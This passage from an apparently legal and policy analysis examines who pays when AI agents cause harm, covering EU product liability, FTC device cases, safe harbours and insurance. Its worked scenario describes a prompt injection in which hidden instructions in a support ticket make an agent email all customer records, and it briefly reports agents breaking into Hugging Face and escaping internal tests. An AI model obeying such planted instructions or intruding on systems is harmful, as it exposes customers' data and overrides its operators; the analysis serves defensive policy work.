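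A sector regulator can use advice to interpret an existing duty. In October 2024, New York's financial regulator sent banks and insurers a letter on how to handle AI risks under its existing cybersecurity rules. The regulator said it was adding no new requirements, but a bank that ignored the letter would struggle to justify that to an examiner. A regulator could also use the Five Eyes guidance to interpret its existing rules. This would reach the deployers that choose agents' credentials, but only in regulated industries.

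Courts can treat official advice as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done. If a shop gave its support agent access to the whole customer table and a thief emailed the table to himself, the customers' lawyers could point out that six government agencies had warned against such broad access. The shop could reply that the advice was general and that almost no support agent would satisfy it. A judge need not accept either argument. Some laws explicitly tie a company's liability to whether it followed security guidance. In Ohio, a company that reasonably follows a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain claims after a data breach.

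Companies can prepare for all three. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises organisations to build "defensible records" of how they reduced their risks. For the shop, this could be as simple as a dated note of which permissions it gave the agent and why.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters.

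The Accord concerns the companies' internal controls, not the settings of agent products. An auditor could find that a company's safety team does excellent work while its coding agent still ships with the sandbox off. The promises also don't bind the volunteers behind OpenClaw or the many smaller companies that sell support agents.

Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so a company may choose its auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor has to check. The Accord could still help buyers of agents later, if the standards come to cover how a company chooses its products' default settings or if government contracts start to require the audits.

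### What purchasing conditions can reach

The main advantage of purchasing conditions is speed, because a buyer can change them whenever a contract comes up for renewal, without a new law. The U.S. Congress required NIST to review its device standards at least every five years, and a five-year cycle would be far too slow for agents. But officials still have to keep purchasing conditions up to date, and OMB's missing guidance for 2026 shows that a government can fall behind even on simpler products such as cameras.

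Contracts can also cover both the vendor's product and the way the buyer deploys it. A public agency that buys an agent is its deployer, so it controls the credentials that product law mostly does not regulate. It could require the vendor to pass the default-settings tests described earlier, give notice before adding a tool, and allow new tests after each major change. It could also order its own staff to give the agent only narrow credentials that expire. A small shop lacks both the bargaining power to demand such terms and the staff to manage such credentials.

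Large vendors are the most likely to comply. Suppose the conditions cost a vendor $500,000 to meet. A vendor that expects $20 million in government sales will pay, while a start-up hoping for $200,000 will not bid. Strict conditions could therefore leave the government with fewer vendors, and those that remain may not have the safest products.

Government purchasing conditions may also benefit other customers, because a provider that has built a safer default can ship it to everyone at almost no extra cost. But the provider could instead keep the protections in a separate government edition and leave other customers with the old settings. A contract could prevent this by requiring the same defaults in the provider's standard product.

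Free software is harder to influence through purchasing conditions, because a project that sells nothing has no contract to lose and people can download its software without signing anything. A ban on use, like the one in the US device law or the reported Chinese restriction on OpenClaw, can keep an unsafe agent off government computers, but everyone else can still use it. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home and gives it access to their email would be safer only if the project changed its defaults for other reasons.

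## Liability when an agent causes harm

Purchasing conditions do little for people harmed by a private company's agent, but liability law may let them claim compensation. The prospect of paying can also lead a provider to fix an unsafe product sooner. In the best-known US federal cases over insecure devices, the makers changed how they worked but paid their customers nothing. A new EU directive will make software companies pay for some harm even if they were careful, but it won't cover a company's wiped database or, in most cases, a customer's leaked records.

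### The US cases against device makers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies for deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

TRENDnet sold home cameras that it advertised as secure. According to the FTC's 2013 complaint, the company sent login details over the internet unencrypted and didn't test its software properly. One flaw made some cameras' video public even when the owners had required a password. After a hacker found the flaw in January 2012, people posted links to live video from almost 700 cameras. The settlement barred TRENDnet from misrepresenting its security. It also required the company to run a security programme,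 get outside assessments of it every two years for 20 years, and help customers fix their cameras for free.

The FTC's 2016 case against ASUS was mainly about defaults. The company's routers came with "admin" as both the user name and the password. The FTC alleged that the default settings of the routers' USB file-sharing feature let anyone on the internet see the shared files. In February 2014 attackers got into more than 12,900 owners' storage devices. ASUS agreed to 20 years of outside assessments and to tell owners about security updates. A company that sold an agent with a similar default would risk a similar complaint.

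The D-Link case showed a limit on the FTC's powers. In January 2017 the FTC alleged that D-Link had left a fixed login, "guest", in its camera software. It also alleged that a private key, which could make malware look like D-Link's own software, had been on a public website for six months. That September a federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data an attacker had taken. The FTC continued with claims that D-Link's advertising was deceptive, and the company settled in 2019. It agreed to test products before release, provide automatic updates and undergo ten years of outside assessments.

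The ruling came from one trial court and doesn't bind other courts. But it suggests the FTC may struggle to act against an unsafe agent before it harms anyone, unless the provider has made false promises about security. None of the three settlements compensated device owners, and California's password law doesn't let owners sue.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for harm from a defective product, even if its maker took every reasonable precaution. It covers products that companies place on the market or first put into service from 9 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed the start date from 10 December. The 1985 law that the directive replaces still applies to older products.

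Software now counts as a product. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the version of the law from just before its adoption, explain that this applies whether people install the software or use it through the cloud. The directive therefore covers hosted agents, many of which fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as the manufacturer, so a shop could be liable for an agent it built.

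A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what other products it will work with, whether it can learn, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer also remains liable for harm from a product it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

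Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. Since most providers can update their agents at any time, they will rarely be able to use the defence.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A provider could hardly use this defense for prompt injection in general, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. It might have a better case if an entirely new kind of attack caused the harm.

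The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a paid agent, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. If a hobbyist downloads and runs a volunteer-written agent and it injures someone, that person would have no claim against the volunteers under the directive.

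### Help with proving a claim

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be difficult for a customer who has never seen the agent's code or logs. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its hijacking tests. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the provider fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
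- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once a claimant proves a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such complexity and add that claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

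A provider owes an injured person the same compensation even if an attacker exploited a defect in its software. But a court can reduce the amount if the person was also at fault, for example by failing to install a security update.

### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no visible progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

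Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria published a draft that month but had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Bulgaria's parliament had not received a bill by 27 November, but the draft would apply retroactively.

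In a country that misses the deadline, people generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Some differences will remain even when every country has finished. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany does for most products. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to rely on technical complexity. A provider could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany on the same facts.

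### Why a wiped business database isn't covered

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The rules exclude property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work.

PocketOS, which lost its production database, would have no claim under these rules because it is a company and the data was for its business. A self-employed photographer is an individual, but she could not claim for her clients' wedding pictures if an agent deleted them, because they are for her work. She could claim for damage to a laptop that she uses for both work and leisure, but not for the loss of files that she uses for both. According to the recitals, lawmakers wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits over data.

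The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if a hijacked agent sent someone's savings to a thief, the victim would have to rely on contract law or the rules on unauthorised payments. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Before the directive was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out that the directive would have limited effect between businesses. If an agent destroys a business's data, the business must instead rely on its contract or prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care).

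Customers can often recover little under their contracts, because software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. A company that pays €200 a month could recover at most €2,400, even if rebuilding its database costs €300,000. The directive forbids such limits on claims by injured individuals but not in contracts between businesses. National law sometimes restricts them, as in the UK, where a limit in a company's standard terms generally has to be reasonable.

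Many US states restrict negligence claims when the only loss is financial and the two sides have a contract. In a case like PocketOS's, the agent's provider could also blame the customer for leaving a powerful token in a file, and the hosting company for erasing the data and backups immediately. A court would have to decide how much each mistake contributed to the loss.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to get evidence and prove causation in negligence claims involving AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

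### Who pays when a ticket leaks customer records

Suppose the shop is in the EU and uses a hosted support agent with access to all 40,000 customer records. A thief submits a ticket with hidden instructions, and the agent emails him every name and address. The thief is clearly liable, but the customers may never find out who he is. If they do, he may live abroad or have no money.

The customers' most obvious claim is against the shop. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company that decides how to use personal data must compensate people for harm caused by a breach of the law, unless it proves it wasn't responsible. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. But the company has to prove its security was appropriate, which would be difficult for a shop that gave the agent access to the whole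 customer table to answer questions about single orders.

The total could be large even if each customer receives little. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation when someone has only lost control of their data. At that rate, 40,000 successful claims would cost the shop €4 million, although far fewer people would probably sue. The shop is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its wrong answers, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer.

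The agent's provider has its own security duties under the GDPR because it processes the records for the shop. If it breached those duties, customers could claim compensation from it directly, and a shop that had already paid them could seek the provider's share. A provider that only sold software for the shop to install would usually not have those duties, because it would never handle the data.

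Under the Product Liability Directive, the customers could claim from the provider only if the leak led to further harm of a kind that the directive covers. For example, a violent former partner might use a leaked address to find and injure a customer. If the customer could show that a defect in the agent led to the injury, the provider would be liable even if it had been careful. The provider would owe her full compensation even if the shop's carelessness had also contributed to the injury, but could then try to recover part of the money from the shop under national law.

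The model's supplier is harder to hold liable. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's provider and the supplier of its model may be separate companies with different obligations. The directive allows an injured person to claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product, and a rented model probably counts as a component. But the supplier would have a defence if the harm came from the agent's design. It could argue that every model sometimes follows hidden instructions, and that the provider should not have let the model send customer records to arbitrary addresses.

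If both companies are liable, the injured customer can recover the full amount from either. The companies then divide the cost between themselves under national law and their contract.

### Defaults, standards and certificates as evidence

The tests and certificates described in earlier sections could also affect who wins in court.

| Fact | In a claim under the directive | In a negligence claim |
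|---|---|---|
| The default settings broke a mandatory safety rule | The court presumes a defect if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of damage | Strong evidence of carelessness |
| The agent fell short of a voluntary standard | Some evidence of a defect, but no presumption | Some evidence of carelessness |
| The agent had a certificate | Some evidence of safety, but no exemption | Some evidence of care, within the certificate's scope |
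| The shop gave the agent more access than it needed | Doesn't reduce what the provider owes an injured customer | Evidence against the shop |

In the directive's first year, claimants will have few mandatory rules to cite in cases about agents. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for secure default settings doesn't apply until December 2027. A customer injured because of an open control panel in early 2027 would probably have to show that the public could expect a safer default. The Five Eyes advice is too vague about default settings to help the customer much.

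A certificate could help either the provider or the shop. If the auditor tested the agent with access to one customer's orders and the shop gave it the whole orders table, the certificate would help the provider blame the shop. If the provider had left its refund tool out of the audit and a thief then used that tool, the shop's lawyers would ask why. AIUC recommends that banks record which system an assessor examined, the limits within which the bank approved it, the remaining risks and who was responsible for the decision. The same record would help a court decide who had accepted which risk.

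Good logs may matter more than a certificate, because they show what happened. AIUC recommends recording what an agent retrieved, which tools it called, which permissions it used and which actions a person approved. In the shop's case, such a log would contain the planted ticket, the database query and the outgoing email. Without that log, it might be impossible to tell whether the agent leaked the records or someone took them using an employee's stolen password.

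### Whether providers should pay more

The case for shifting liability to providers is that one provider can protect thousands of customers by changing a default. Anderson found that banks took more care with cash machines when they had to pay for fraud.

European politicians disagree about whether AI needs a new liability law. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for one in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, although parts of it don't apply yet. The Act sets requirements and fines, but doesn't itself provide compensation for someone whose records an agent has leaked.

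Van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when agents cause harm before commercial release. A manufacturer isn't liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Someone harmed by an agent that escaped from a company's internal test would therefore probably have to prove negligence. Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

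The main argument against making providers pay for all harm is that deployers decide what an agent can access. Suppose a shop's agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked each year. If the agent can access the whole customer table, a hijacking would cost €500,000, so the expected loss is €10,000 a year. The shop could spend €1,000 a year on narrower credentials, which would cut the cost of a hijacking to €5,000. The provider could halve the chance of a hijacking by spending €20 a year per customer.

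Both precautions are worth the money, and together they would reduce the expected loss to €50 a year. But if the provider had to pay for every loss, the shop would have no financial reason to spend the €1,000. If the contract left every loss with the shop, the provider would have little reason to spend the €20. Dividing the loss according to what each party controls preserves both incentives, although lawsuits over the division can be slow and expensive.

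Attackers may find new methods after a provider releases its agent, so a provider that followed the best available advice might still face large claims. Supporters of liability without fault can reply that the price of an agent should include the harm it causes, even harm that nobody could have prevented. That works if providers can estimate their losses or insure against them, but small companies may leave the market if they can't do either.

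Broader liability would be hardest on open-source projects. Volunteers earn no money from an agent to pay claims with, and many would stop publishing if they could lose their homes over a flaw. The exemption for non-commercial software therefore seems right, but it leaves some victims with nobody to sue except the person who ran the agent. A company that makes money from open-source software has less reason to expect an exemption.

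### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it has met certain security requirements. Under Ohio's data breach law, the company has to prove that it followed a recognised security framework, and the level of security required depends on the company's size and how sensitive its data is.

The FTC's settlement with D-Link similarly let the company rely on certification under IEC 62443-4-1, an international standard for secure development. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, with a safe harbour for those that developed their software securely, but Congress didn't pass such a law.

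In a 2024 paper for Lawfare, Jim Dempsey proposed that a company be liable if its product had any of a short list of well-known faults, such as a fixed password. A company that avoided those faults and followed a good development process would be protected from claims over more complex flaws. For agents, the list could include a control panel that accepts commands from strangers, tokens stored where the agent's own tools can read them, and tools that are on by default but not needed for any advertised task.

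California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI developers. Developers could then have used the certificate in their defence if sued for injury or property damage. They might, however, look for the least demanding certifier, as with the website privacy seals. A mistake by the certifier would then deprive victims of compensation as well as mislead buyers.

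A safe harbour based on product tests would be harder to abuse, because a claimant's expert could repeat the tests. To give providers more certainty, the law could presume that a provider had taken reasonable care if its agent passed the tests of default settings and credentials. A claimant could overcome the presumption by showing, for instance, that the provider knew of a specific way to steal records and did not fix it.

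EU countries have little freedom to create safe harbours for claims under the Product Liability Directive. National laws can't limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person, even by capping the amount. A country could still offer a safe harbour for negligence claims by businesses, if it didn't conflict with other EU law. That would at least leave the risk with companies that chose to use an agent rather than with customers who had no say.

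### What insurers cover

Companies often have several insurance policies that could cover losses from an agent, but most standard wordings predate agents. Their terms vary widely, so the table gives only typical results.

| Policy | A ticket makes the agent leak records | The agent deletes a database by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's cyber insurance | Often pays for notifying customers and defending claims, if the policy treats a misled agent as a security failure | May pay to restore the data, if the policy covers mistakes as well as attacks |
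| The provider's professional liability insurance | May cover a claim by the shop | May cover a claim by the shop |
| General liability insurance | Usually covers injury and physical damage, but not leaked data | Usually excludes lost data |

Coverage could depend on the policy's wording about security failures. The agent in the ticket attack used a valid credential, so an insurer might argue that there was no unauthorised access. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to its policies to make clear that they cover security failures caused by AI.

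Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Other companies offer specialist cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, Armilla began offering cover for AI failures through the Lloyd's market in 2025, and AIUC links its insurance to certification.

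Insurers have reason to be cautious, partly because a single flaw could affect many customers at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €100,000, it will pay an average of €1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years on average. If all the shops use the same agent and one flaw affects them all, the average cost is the same, but the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then €100 million in a single year.

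Insurers could reduce this risk by asking for the figures that AIUC suggests banks and regulators track: how many records an agent can reach, how much money it can move and how quickly, how many institutions share the same model or platform, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. They could then charge less for an agent with narrow credentials, which would give even a small shop a reason to limit access before anything goes wrong.

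The new EU rules may leave some companies without the insurance cover they expect. Reed Smith advises companies to check how their product, cyber and professional liability policies treat software, lost data and psychological injury. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German notice for insurance brokers, warns of possible gaps in business policies from 9 December. Brokers benefit from such warnings, but a company that builds its own agent may not realise that the directive can treat it as a manufacturer.
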